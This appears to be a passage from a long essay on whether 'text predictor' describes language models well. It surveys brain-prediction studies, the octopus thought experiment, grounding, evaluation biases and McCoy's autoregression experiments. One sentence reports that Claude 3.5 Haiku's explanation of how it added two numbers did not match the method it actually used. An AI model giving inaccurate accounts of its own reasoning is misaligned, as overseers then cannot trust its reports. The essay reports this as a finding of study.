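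In the same study, 50 other people guessed the words of the podcast. Their most common guess matched GPT-2's top prediction for 49% of the words. The words that were predictable for people were also largely predictable for GPT-2, with a correlation of 0.79 when GPT-2 could use at least 100 preceding words. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that brains and language models both continuously predict the next word, although they stressed that the internal mechanisms differ.

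In April 2026, *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues) seriously challenged that conclusion. Neighbouring words carry information about each other. In a detective story, for example, the word "Holmes" is a strong hint that the previous word was "Sherlock". A statistical program that knows the next word is "Holmes" can therefore predict some of the brain's response to "Sherlock", even if the listener's brain has predicted nothing.

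Schönmann and colleagues first reproduced the effect in three people who had each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. It appeared even when they represented each word by arbitrary numbers unrelated to its meaning. They then ran the same analysis on the sound of the speech instead of the brain recordings. Sound waves can't predict words, but the next word still "predicted" the sound that came before it, and did so better when the word was easy to guess. Researchers had taken these same two results as evidence of prediction in the brain. Both also appeared in the sound of the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues had used, and the corrections that researchers had proposed didn't remove them.

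The 2022 study also found that when GPT-2 guessed the next word wrongly, brain activity before the word fitted the wrong guess better than the word that actually followed. The brain may have been making the same mistaken prediction, but the match could also reflect its response to the preceding words. GPT-2 works out its guess from those words, so the guess should carry more information about them than an unexpected word does.

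Schönmann and colleagues don't deny that people predict as they listen. They suggest a stricter test of whether the brain contains more information about the next word than the preceding speech does. Their recordings didn't pass this test, though they think less noisy recordings might.

Other recent work also suggests that next-word prediction isn't the main reason for the match between models and brains. Merlin (2022), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, altered models to separate several influences and found that better prediction didn't explain all of the improvement in the match. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports that models trained on 100 million words, about as much as a child might realistically encounter, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. Further gains in prediction didn't improve the match. In *Interpreting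 Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026), the most general features best explained activity in the language areas, which fits Antonello and Huth's account. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) attributes the match to abstraction but acknowledges that the reasons for it remain unclear.

### Does the brain learn by predicting?

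All these experiments recorded people who already knew the language, so they can show something about how people process a sentence but very little about how they learned to. In *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (2026), a commentary on the work by Schönmann and colleagues, Antonello writes that how the brain learns is perhaps the most important open question in neuroscience. Predictive coding is among the most prominent proposed answers. He asks for experiments that intervene in the brain, as researchers already do with artificial networks, because a match between recordings and a model is only a correlation.

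Neuroscientists also disagree about how neurons would carry out such learning. In the classical theory, separate neurons represent predictions and errors, but *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model* notes that evidence for these neurons is limited. *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* proposes that the same neurons represent first the prediction and then the outcome, and that the change between the two serves as the error. The brain could therefore learn by prediction even if the classical theory is wrong.

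Brains also learn from reward. *The Temporal Scaffolding of Sensory Organization* explains that an animal can learn from the difference between the reward it expected and the one it got. The animal is predicting how well things will turn out for it, which is a different task from predicting everything it will see and hear. A language model predicting existing text has no equivalent to this reward prediction.

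Alexander writes that neuroscience increasingly considers predictive coding a key organising principle of the brain. The idea has many supporters, but the Wikipedia definition he quotes presents it as a theory, and he then restates it as a fact about how people learn. If the theory is right, people are an example of a system that learned mainly by predicting and can think, and they would be a much closer parallel to language models than evolution is. A sceptic could still hold that predicting sensations teaches a system things that predicting text can't. If the theory is wrong, Alexander loses that parallel, but the counterexample from evolution would still hold.

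### Reasons, babies and clocks

People ask for the salt because they want it, even if a listener could have predicted the request. In the comments on Alexander's post, readers objected that his account leaves out what moves people to speak. Capraro (2026) makes a fuller version of this objection in *LLMorphism*. He argues that people use language as creatures with bodies, needs, feelings and social obligations, who face the consequences of what they say and can be held to account for it. He also points out that many theories of the predictive brain give a central place to the body and to action, so someone can accept one of them without having to conclude that people are like language models.

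This shows that "predictor" is a very incomplete description of a person. Alexander would probably agree, since he says the same about models. To argue from this that models don't understand, a sceptic would have to show that understanding depends on needs or motives. That isn't obvious in every case, since a bored student can understand a proof they never wanted to hear.

Another difference is that children know something about the world before they learn words, whereas a base model trained on text has only words to learn from. Babies recognise faces and reach for toys months before their first word, so a child who learns the word "ball" already knows a good deal about balls. A doctor who commented on Alexander's post adds that newborns have had months of sound, taste and touch in the womb. This difference fits Alexander's account, in which people begin by predicting sensations, not words.

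Some of what children bring to language may also be innate. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that they are born with a universal grammar that limits which languages are possible. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) reviews evidence, which he calls tentative, that models can learn the nested structure of sentences from about as much text as a child hears. This evidence weakens the claim that nobody could learn grammar from examples alone, but it doesn't show that children learn it the way models do.

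Two systems can share a description at one level and differ at others. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch both keep time, but they use different mechanisms. Alexander allows for this when he says that the algorithms of people and models will differ and that some of the differences might be important. His negative conclusion is therefore safer than his slogan. The fact that a model learned by prediction doesn't by itself justify saying that people really think while models only predict. But concluding that a model thinks as people do would require evidence about what each of them computes.

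### Too grand and too small

Comparisons of this kind can also go wrong by measuring an animal or a machine against an inflated picture of what people can do. Cameron Buckner, who with Millière named the redescription fallacy, had earlier coined the term "anthropofabulation" for this mistake, which he saw in research on animal minds. The word combines anthropocentrism, the habit of taking people as the standard, with confabulation, a sincere but false account of one's own mind. Someone would make this mistake by denying that a chimpanzee understands what others see on the grounds that it relies on cues such as the direction of their gaze, without asking how much people rely on the same cues.

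Commenters on Astral Codex Ten argued about language models that fail at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move a stack of discs between pegs without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With eight discs it takes 255 moves, and one commenter said that most people could easily do this in their heads without a mistake. Anyone who wants to hold the failure against the models should first test people, because although some may succeed, most would probably lose track long before the end.

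Hussain and colleagues point out that people also rely on memory in many tasks that look like pure reasoning, so they see a similar mistake when critics say that a model isn't thinking because it only reproduces patterns from its training. They cite research on how practice affects performance on a well-known test of abstract puzzles, and recommend modesty about human thought because researchers still understand little of how it works. The comparison with people corrects the standard for judging whether a model thinks, but it doesn't show that any model meets that standard.

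Capraro warns of the opposite mistake, which he calls LLMorphism and defines as the biased belief that human cognition works like a large language model. People used to take fluent speech as a sign of a mind, which led them to see minds in chatbots. He suggests that some now reverse the inference and conclude that if models can talk like people, perhaps people think like models. This doesn't follow, because similar words can come from very different processes.

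He expects the belief to spread partly by analogy and partly through vocabulary. People have long described the mind in terms of the latest technology, from hydraulics to computers, and they can now borrow words such as "hallucination", "training data" and "next-token prediction". One commenter on Alexander's post quoted "Look on my works, ye mighty, and..." and asked whether readers had just caught themselves predicting the next token. They probably had, but finishing a famous line from memory is a small and unusually predictable part of what people do with language.

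Capraro says there is no direct evidence yet of how common LLMorphism is, and he presents its dangers as hypotheses. Employers might come to see workers as producers of text and therefore easy to replace, and doctors might give too much weight to what patients say and too little to how they look. Capraro doesn't object to every comparison between people and models, since people do predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned. Alexander's argument doesn't fit the definition well, because it starts from a theory of how brains learn rather than from the fact that models sound human.

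Capraro's contrast between people and models isn't quite even, though. He describes people by their bodies, feelings and responsibilities, but models mainly as systems trained to capture statistical regularities in language. This is the mismatch of levels that Alexander complained about. Calling every form of the belief that people think like language models biased is also too quick, because how far the two are alike is partly a question for experiment. The belief is biased when it is based on fluent speech alone.

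## What is missed when a system is judged through a window of text?

Most people who judge a language model know it only from what it writes, which limits what they can learn about it. A model trained only on text has a similar limit, because it can learn about people and the world only from what people have written.

Each limit can lead people to underestimate or overestimate a model. People who focus on how little reaches the model may conclude that it can't know anything about the world, and people impressed by the amount of writing may assume that it contains everything important. An observer may also take a wrong answer as proof that a model lacks an ability, or a fluent answer as proof that it has it.

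### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn its meaning. They illustrate this with a story, which *To Dissect an Octopus* retells. Two people, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages in English through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and listens for a long time. It is good at finding patterns in the messages but has never seen any of the things the two people write about. Eventually it gets lonely, cuts B off and answers A in B's place.

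The octopus might manage small talk, but Bender and Koller expect it to fail in two other situations because it doesn't know what words such as "rope" and "coconut" refer to. In the first, A builds a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions and asks what B thinks of it. In the second, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon.

Bender and Koller's argument applies to any system that learns from text alone, whether or not it learns by prediction. The octopus would understand the messages no better if it had learned to sort them by topic instead of continuing them. Unlike the bare dismissal, their argument includes a reason why such a system can't understand.

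Bender and Koller make two claims that need separate answers. First, as *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out, they define meaning as the link between a form and what the speaker wants to communicate with it, so a system that has only the forms fails to understand by definition. Second, according to Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, they predict that more complicated questions would necessarily reveal how shallow the octopus's understanding is.

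If the octopus stands for a language model, the forecast has held up badly, since chat models now routinely comment sensibly on improvised catapults. But an octopus that has overheard two islanders has far less to learn from than a model that has read physics textbooks, building manuals and advice on bears. Bender and Koller can also reply that good answers don't affect their definition of meaning. In that case nothing the octopus writes could count as evidence that it understands, and the argument depends on whether the octopus really cannot connect words to speakers' intentions and to real coconuts.

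*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects to the story because a creature that joins a conversation out of loneliness must already have some concept of communication. Bender and Koller could answer this by removing the loneliness. The paper's more useful point is that "understanding" can mean different things. Text is obviously enough for learning how words and ideas are related, but understanding in the sense of being able to do things in the world, such as tie a rope, also requires motor skills.

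### Can words learned from text refer to anything?

People often refer to things they have never seen, such as quarks and ancient cities, which most of us know about only from books, diagrams and other people. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, use this fact in a more general account of how a system's internal state can be about something in the world. On their account, the state must carry information about the thing, perhaps through a long and indirect chain of causes. Evolution, learning or training must also have preserved the state because carrying that information helped the system succeed.

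Text can meet the first condition, because the people who write it live in the world and their writing reflects what happens there. For the second, Coelho Mollo and Millière point mainly to post-training. When developers train a model to give accurate answers, its success depends on how things are in the world, so training preserves states that carry the relevant information. They suggest more tentatively that predicting text alone can sometimes be enough, for instance in board games, where a network that tracks the board predicts legal moves better.

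The octopus meets the first condition, since real coconuts help cause A's messages about coconuts. It is doubtful that the octopus meets the second while it only listens, because nothing has yet depended on whether it was right about coconuts rather than about the next message. A chat model that developers have corrected for false statements is in a better position than the octopus, so the thought experiment doesn't apply directly to the assistants people use.

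Two readers who commented on this account thought its conditions were too weak. One wrote that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding more causes doesn't change this in principle. The other observed that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers to guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept much of this, because they say that a system can have internal states with content without having a mind or understanding language. But if a controller also meets their conditions, then even very simple systems can refer to the world, and a model's ability to do so is only a small step towards understanding.

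*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) responds to the octopus argument with evidence from neural networks. Researchers have found that a simple linear map can closely align the internal representations of networks trained only on text with those of networks trained only on images. The relations between words therefore preserve much of the relations between the things pictured. But finding the map usually takes some examples of words paired with pictures, which the octopus doesn't have.

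In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) describe a case that is harder to reconcile with the view that a model can only pass on references people have already made. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts under the new name. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although nobody in the training text had used it for him.

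Lederman and Mahowald consider whether a name in a model's answer gets its reference from the intentions of the people who rated the model's answers, its developers, the user or the reader, and they find a problem with each. If the user's intention supplied the reference, for example, the name would refer to nobody when a random process happened to produce the same request, which seems wrong to them. They think the reader is the most promising candidate. But a frog might evolve to croak something like "rain" on nights before rain, and although an English speaker could learn about the weather from the croak, it would not be an English word.

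A sceptic could also reply that the Starlight description uses old words, such as "French Revolution", which could get their reference from the training text. The new name would then just be short for the description. Lederman and Mahowald's other example avoids this reply. A model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and describes it using the names. Because the picture is new, no earlier writer can have referred to it. But unlike a coconut, a picture made of characters is something a model can receive in full.

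### What the text leaves out

Even if a model's words refer to things, a piece of text may not reveal what its writer meant. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, use Wittgenstein's example of a builder who shouts "Slab!" to a co-worker. The word means a slab, but the builder means "Bring me the slab", and the co-worker knows this from the situation. Cheng and Cotterell express the general point in the terms of information theory:

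H(*M* | *U*) = H(*M* | *U*, *C*) + I(*M*; *C* | *U*)

Here *M* is the meaning the speaker intends, *U* is the utterance and *C* is the context. The left side is how uncertain the meaning is to someone who has only the utterance. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains for a listener who also knows the context, and it is usually small. The last term is the information about the meaning that the context adds. Cheng and Cotterell use this equation to derive an upper limit on how often anyone can recover the intended meaning from the utterance alone. More training text cannot raise this limit, because the limit depends on how people use the language.

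Cheng and Cotterell tested the limit on 904,996 lines from Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can omit a pronoun when the listener can work it out, as in "have chewing gum?" for "do you have chewing gum?", and about a fifth of the lines omitted one. The task was to name the pronoun, whether or not it was stated. A simple rule, which gives the stated pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I", was right 85% of the time. The calculated ceiling on accuracy was about 93%, and none of six models with up to 14 billion weights did much better than the rule. Assuming that every stated pronoun is named correctly, the rule gets about a quarter of the omitted ones right, and the ceiling corresponds to about two thirds. Cheng and Cotterell describe the lines by just 13 forms, one for each of 12 pronouns and one for no pronoun, so the ceiling may not account for clues elsewhere in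 a line.

The limit applies to people too. A Mandarin speaker given only one line of subtitles would have to guess who had the chewing gum. The result therefore shows how little a single line contains, not that models are bad at understanding it. Cheng and Cotterell add that larger models might come closer to the ceiling than theirs did.

Missing context can also make a predictor too confident. *The Need for an External Observer* (Corielli, 2026) distinguishes how people continue a text in a particular situation, given their goals and the facts, from the average over all the situations that fit the same text. A model that has learned everything it can from text alone can predict only the average.

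In a simplified version of his example, a string of digits comes from one of two equally likely sources. One source always alternates between 0 and 1, and the other tosses a fair coin for each digit. The string so far is 0 1 0 1 0. The alternating source was certain to continue the first digit in this way, while the coin had a chance of 1 in 16. The probability of the alternating source is therefore 16/17, or about 0.94, and the best prediction gives the next digit a probability of

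0.94 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.97

of being 1. If the digits actually come from the coin, the true chance is 0.5, so the predictor is badly overconfident. Yet it has made no mistake. Sixteen out of every seventeen strings that begin this way come from the alternating source, and a person who saw only the digits should answer the same.

Corielli then adds a signal about the source, which could be a retrieved document, the output of a tool or a human check. Suppose a witness who is right 90% of the time reports that the digits come from the coin. This lowers the probability of the alternating source only from 0.94 to 0.64, so the predictor still favours the wrong source. The report changes which source it favours only if the witness's reliability exceeds the predictor's confidence, which is 94% here. The model must also have learned to treat such reports as evidence. Raising the sampling temperature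 is no substitute, because it makes the output more random even when the source does alternate.

Many current systems receive more than a single passage of prose. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), also uses the term "large language model" for transformers that process images, computer code and commands to tools. Cheng and Cotterell count earlier conversation as context, so a model with a large context window can also read much of what their test withheld. An hour of dialogue before the line about chewing gum would often make clear who was speaking to whom.

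Images could settle it as well, but only if they show the scene. Three of the six models in the Mandarin test had trained on images and did no better, since they received only the same line of text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referring to the world. A model that takes in pixels may represent only patterns among pixels, and a language model that passes commands to a separate robot controller doesn't become able to refer just because the robot moves. They see a difference in systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language, the state of the robot's body and its actions. This training preserves some internal states because they help the robot choose actions that work. Likewise, an octopus with a camera on the beach would know more about coconuts only if it learned to connect the pictures with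 the messages.

### When a wrong answer misleads

Someone who sees only an exchange with a model also has too little context to judge it. A student can pass a test by cheating, or fail it from nerves despite knowing the subject. Psychologists therefore distinguish performance, how well someone does on a task, from competence, the capacity to do it under ideal conditions. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that researchers often warn that a model may pass a test without the ability behind it, but rarely consider that it may fail despite having the ability. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always shows a missing ability, when something unrelated to the ability may have caused it.

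The wording of a test can hide what a model is able to do. To find out whether a model is sensitive to grammar, a researcher can ask it which of two sentences is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or compare the probabilities the model assigns to them. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that comparing the probabilities often gives better results. To answer the question, the model must judge grammar explicitly, which is a different skill from following it.

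Unequal test conditions can also distort comparisons between models and people. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than models on sentences with clauses nested inside each other, such as "The keys that the man near the doors holds are rusty", where "are" has to agree with the distant "keys". But Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. According to Millière and Rathkopf, when Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. They also handled deeper nesting than anyone had tested on people, so there are no human scores to compare for those sentences.

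A model may also need more computation than the test allows. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can repeat part of its internal computation before it writes a word. They had it fill in what was too big in a sentence about someone who tried to put glow sticks in mason jars but had to get larger jars. With the same weights, the model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more. Most assistants instead get extra computation by writing out intermediate steps before they answer.

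Letter counting is the most familiar case. In 2024 chat models became notorious for saying that "strawberry" contains two r's. This seems absurd to people who see the word on a screen, but a model doesn't receive the letters. GPT-4, for example, receives "metaphysics" as "met", "aph" and "ysics". To count the letter s, the model must have learned from other text that the last token contains two of them. Someone who had only heard the word would have a similar problem. The mistake shows that the model has poor access to spelling, and perhaps that it counts badly, but it reveals very little about whether the model understands what metaphysics is.

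Current assistants can get around this problem by writing the word out one letter at a time, which makes each letter a separate token, or by running code that counts the letters. A model that does neither can still miscount. "Strawberry" is no longer a good test, because so many people have written about it that a model could recall the answer.

The same kind of explanation can be used to excuse every failure. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that models could match average human performance on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then reordered the alphabet, and the models did much worse. Webb and colleagues replied that this failure doesn't show that models lack analogical reasoning, because the new puzzle requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool. But keeping track of an unfamiliar order is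 arguably part of what the puzzle is meant to test.

Millière and Rathkopf say that an extra demand excuses a failure only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Experiments can check whether the demand lowers performance, as Lampinen did by adding examples to the prompt. Whether it is independent depends on what people mean by "analogical reasoning". Even a good excuse may not matter to someone who needs the job done. For example, a proofreading tool that can't detect individual letters proofreads poorly, however competent it would be under ideal conditions.

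A model's success can also be dismissed because of how the model achieved it. Millière and Rathkopf use the term mechanistic chauvinism for the assumption that a model which solves a problem differently from people has no general ability to solve it. They reply that the method should be judged by whether it works on new cases. An addition algorithm can pass this test even if no person would use it, whereas a table of memorised sums fails. This mistake differs from anthropofabulation, which exaggerates what people can do, because someone could describe human arithmetic accurately and still refuse to accept any other method.

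They also consider the reply that human thought is the right standard because people are the only certain example of thinking with language. They agree that research has to start from human abilities, but as a guide to what to look for, not a list of requirements. If a model uses an unfamiliar method that fails on new problems, the failure is still a good reason to deny that the model has the ability, but the unfamiliarity of the method is not.

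### When a good answer misleads

In the mid-1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in what the user typed and replied with a stock remark or a question made from the user's words. Weizenbaum was disturbed to find that people confided in it and credited it with understanding. Researchers now use the term "Eliza effect" for the tendency to see a mind behind text that a much simpler process produced.

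The effect is a serious problem for anyone who judges language models by conversation, because the models are trained on text full of people expressing beliefs, doubts and feelings. A model can reproduce the phrases we normally take as signs of these states whether or not it has anything like them. Post-training a model to sound friendly and attentive probably makes the problem worse.

Some philosophers nevertheless think behaviour is the right evidence. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if assuming that it does explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald describe a good explanation as one that predicts accurately in a wide range of situations and is easy to use. ELIZA fails this test even if it fools someone for an hour, because treating it as a lookup table predicts its behaviour, including its mistakes, better than treating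 it as a creature with beliefs.

Lederman and Mahowald think language models may pass. Suppose someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks for a list of facts about Lu. The model may write that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. In principle, one could explain this from the training text and the weights, but nobody can do the calculation by hand. Assuming that the model believes Lu is a professor is much easier, and it predicts most of what the model will write. The assumption remains useful if the model invents that Lu teaches at Harvard, since one can then predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If the model's answers about Lu were wildly inconsistent, the assumption would stop being useful, and interpretationists would withdraw it.

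Blockhead, Ned Block's imaginary lookup machine, is a difficult case for interpretationism. Its conversation is just as easy to predict from supposed beliefs as a person's, so an interpretationist who looks only at the conversation would have to credit it with beliefs. But the same words could come from a thinker or from a lookup table, so what produced them can't be logically deduced from the conversation alone.

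A real language model, however, can't be such a table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of different sequences of 100 tokens is

50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

A lookup table with an entry for every possible sequence of 100 tokens, which is no more than a long paragraph, would need far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰). Most of these sequences are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each point, the table would still need 10¹⁰⁰ entries. Llama 3.1 405B has about 4 × 10¹¹ weights. It can store some passages word for word, but for nearly all the text it might receive, it has to use the same weights for an enormous number of different sequences.

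So a long conversation about unfamiliar matters is better evidence than Block's example suggests, because it rules out a complete table in practice. It doesn't show which of the possible compact methods the model uses, and some of them may be shallow, as ELIZA's keyword rules were. An observer can narrow the possibilities by asking questions to which a shallow rule and a more general method would give different answers. Asking the model how it reached an answer is less reliable. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 didn't match the method it had used, and nobody could have known this from the account alone.

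## When is "text predictor" an accurate and useful description?

People talking with a language model can easily forget that it isn't a person, and some researchers recommend calling it a text predictor as a reminder. Others use the description to predict where a model is likely to fail, and some of their predictions have come true.

### A reminder for users

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) revisits his claim in an earlier article that a bare-bones language model doesn't really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". This sounds like dismissing language models as mere text predictors, but by "bare-bones" he means the network alone, without the surrounding program that makes it a chatbot.

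In Shanahan's article, Alice asks her friend Bob and a chatbot which country lies south of Rwanda, and both answer Burundi. Shanahan doesn't mind if Alice says they both knew, as long as she remembers that the network's output in effect answers a different question, namely which words are likely to come next, given how people write. Bob can look at a map or ask somebody else and change his mind, while the network by itself has no way to check its answer against anything.

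Its task also doesn't distinguish fact from fiction. "Neil Armstrong" is a likely continuation of a sentence about the first person on the Moon, and "the Shire" is a likely continuation of one about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed. The difference mattered in the American lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca*, which Lin mentions, where lawyers cited court cases that an AI system had made up. A correctly formatted citation is likely text in a legal brief whether or not the case exists, so a lawyer who thought of the system as a text predictor would have had good reason to look the cases up.

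Shanahan says he never held the view that Grzankowski and colleagues ascribe to him, that a language model is just a next-token predictor. He does regret some of his wording, such as his claim that many tasks requiring intelligence in people can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, where he would now write "cast as". Following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, he focuses on how people should use words. When he says that models don't literally have beliefs, he means that the word "belief" isn't always appropriate for what a model writes, even if it would be appropriate for a person who said the same thing.

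In Shanahan's view, the word belongs originally to people and animals, which find things out and then act differently. A network that only returns probabilities is too passive for the word to apply. A chatbot comes a little closer, and he is happy to say loosely that ChatGPT "thinks you wrote a paper I've never heard of". But a chatbot that deals only in text can't go and see whether a pot across the room is full of water. The word needs fewer caveats for a system that takes in images or can search the web and run code, and fewer still for one that controls a robot and could go over to the pot.

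Someone can hold this position and still credit models with considerable abilities. It is a recommendation about language, and interpretationists, who apply the word "belief" wherever it explains behaviour well, can reasonably reject it. Shanahan made a stronger claim in the earlier article, that a network's internal mechanisms can't in themselves be sensitive to whether the words it predicts are true. The predictor description doesn't support that claim, because people often write what is true, so a network that tracked which statements are true could predict their text better.

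### Human answers without a human mind

Some researchers have proposed replacing human participants in psychology experiments with language models, which they call "silicon samples". *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (Lin, 2024) identifies six fallacies behind this proposal. One is equating token prediction with human intelligence. This is roughly the reverse of the redescription fallacy, since a researcher who commits it sees that a model predicts human answers well and concludes that it has human-like intelligence.

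A person who completes Lin's example prompt, "Mao Zedong was...", is usually giving an opinion, but a model's completion depends on whose writing it learned from. Lin expects a model trained only on English or traditional Chinese text to be more negative about Mao than one trained only on simplified Chinese, unless post-training has made it neutral. A psychologist who treated the completion as a participant's attitude would be measuring the developer's choice of texts and training.

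People's opinions of Mao also depend on what they have read, so this dependence alone doesn't distinguish them from models. But a person normally has one opinion at a time, while a model can continue the sentence as many different authors would. Lin adds that trivial changes to a question's wording, which people would ignore, can change a model's answer considerably. Both differences are good reasons to check results from models against results from people.

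Other parts of the argument go too far. Lin wrote in 2024 that language models have no minds, and that without contact with the physical world they can't acquire the knowledge needed to approximate a world model. But the Othello network learned only from lists of moves, and it had a world model in the modest sense. In a more moderate 2026 paper, Lin credits models with "functional understanding" in limited areas, meaning that they can use information appropriately across tasks, and denies them only the human kind that comes with a body and experience. Lin also calls the predictor description accurate, but misleading as a complete account or as a reason to dismiss models as trivial. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*, the published version of the 2024 argument, distinguishes similar outputs from similar processes. That distinction is enough to support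 the warning to psychologists, whether or not models have minds.

### Predicting a predictor's mistakes

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses the description "text predictor" to forecast how language models will behave. It argues that one can learn a lot about a system from the problem that shaped it. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year and has to find them again, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which relies much less on buried seeds. People get back pain partly because our spines evolved in animals that walked on four legs. If language models were similarly shaped by next-token prediction, also called autoregression, it should leave traces in their behavior even when people use them for something else.

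McCoy and colleagues looked for these traces in tasks where probability should be irrelevant. They expected models to do better on common tasks than on equally difficult rare ones, and better when the correct answer is likely text. They expected likely input text to help too, but less.

One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" Decoding means moving every letter back, and the method is the same whatever the message is. Bayes' rule shows why the message might still matter to a predictor. The most probable output for a given input is the one with the highest value of

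P(input | output) × P(output)

where the first factor measures how well the output fits the coded message and the second is how likely the output is as a piece of text. Only one message fits exactly. A perfect decoder would give all the others a first factor of zero, and the second factor would make no difference. But a network's estimates are rarely perfect. Suppose it gives the true message a first factor of 0.9 and a wrong message 0.1, and the wrong message is 20 times as likely as a piece of English. The probability of the true message is then only

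0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 20) ≈ 0.31

McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a model actually performs this calculation, only that its behaviour should show the same bias.

They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on sentences from a news site, then on versions with unlikely words of the same length, and finally on versions with the words shuffled. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones. It showed similar differences on other tasks:

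| Task | GPT-4's accuracy in the likelier case | GPT-4's accuracy in the less likely case |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | 51% (likely answer) | 13% (unlikely answer) |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% (likely answer) | 53% (unlikely answer) |
| Translating into Pig Latin | 42% (common version) | 23% (rare version) |
| Encoding a message in a shift cipher | 21% (likely input) | 11% (unlikely input) |

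GPT-4 also gave a fluent but wrong answer when it had to decode a sentence with a shift of 12, which is over a hundred times rarer on the internet than a shift of 13. The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but GPT-4 wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Someone who slipped up while moving letters would misspell a word, not write a fluent sentence about something else. Tokens hide individual letters from the model, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly.

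These figures are out of date. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023, and in most of the experiments McCoy and colleagues asked for the answer directly, without asking the model to work in steps. They claimed that some cases are harder for language models than others, not that models are incapable of them. They also analysed only next-token prediction and left post-training for future work, although both models had been through it.

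### After training on reasoning

OpenAI's o1, released as a preview in September 2024, was trained with reinforcement learning to solve problems in steps before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the same researchers gave it some of their earlier tasks. On the shift cipher, it was right 92% of the time for the most likely messages and 47% for the least likely. It did far better than GPT-4 on both, but the gap between them was still 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

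The gap between common and rare tasks, by contrast, had nearly disappeared. o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%. Scores this close to perfect can hide a difference in difficulty, so McCoy and colleagues made some tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It also decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12, unless the message was a very likely one. On the original acronym tasks, it used far more reasoning tokens for second letters than for first letters.

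McCoy and colleagues attribute o1's improvement to its training on reasoning and its remaining gaps to its training on next-token prediction. They had predicted the direction of the gap, and o1 could have proved them wrong by decoding nonsense as accurately as news. That makes their explanation more convincing, though an explanation that can account for both improvement and failure is less impressive because it is hard to refute. The exact cause is still uncertain, since the bias towards likely text might affect each step as the model writes it or which line of reasoning the model settles on.

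More recent tests are less direct. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) evaluates a method for generating instructions that give a model an explicit strategy for a task. On the shift cipher, the instructions helped most with uncommon shifts, possibly because they told models what to do when the count runs past the end of the alphabet. Llama 3.1 405B improved noticeably, while GPT-4o got worse and often mixed up the positions of "s" and "t". At least for Llama, part of the difficulty with rare shifts seems to be finding the right procedure, which instructions can supply.

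In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small Gemma and Llama models strings of random letters and asked which alphabet shift had produced them. All 26 shifts were equally plausible, yet every model clearly favoured some over others, and the favoured shifts differed between models. One would expect this if a model relies on its training when the input contains no evidence, but the study didn't measure whether such preferences cause mistakes.

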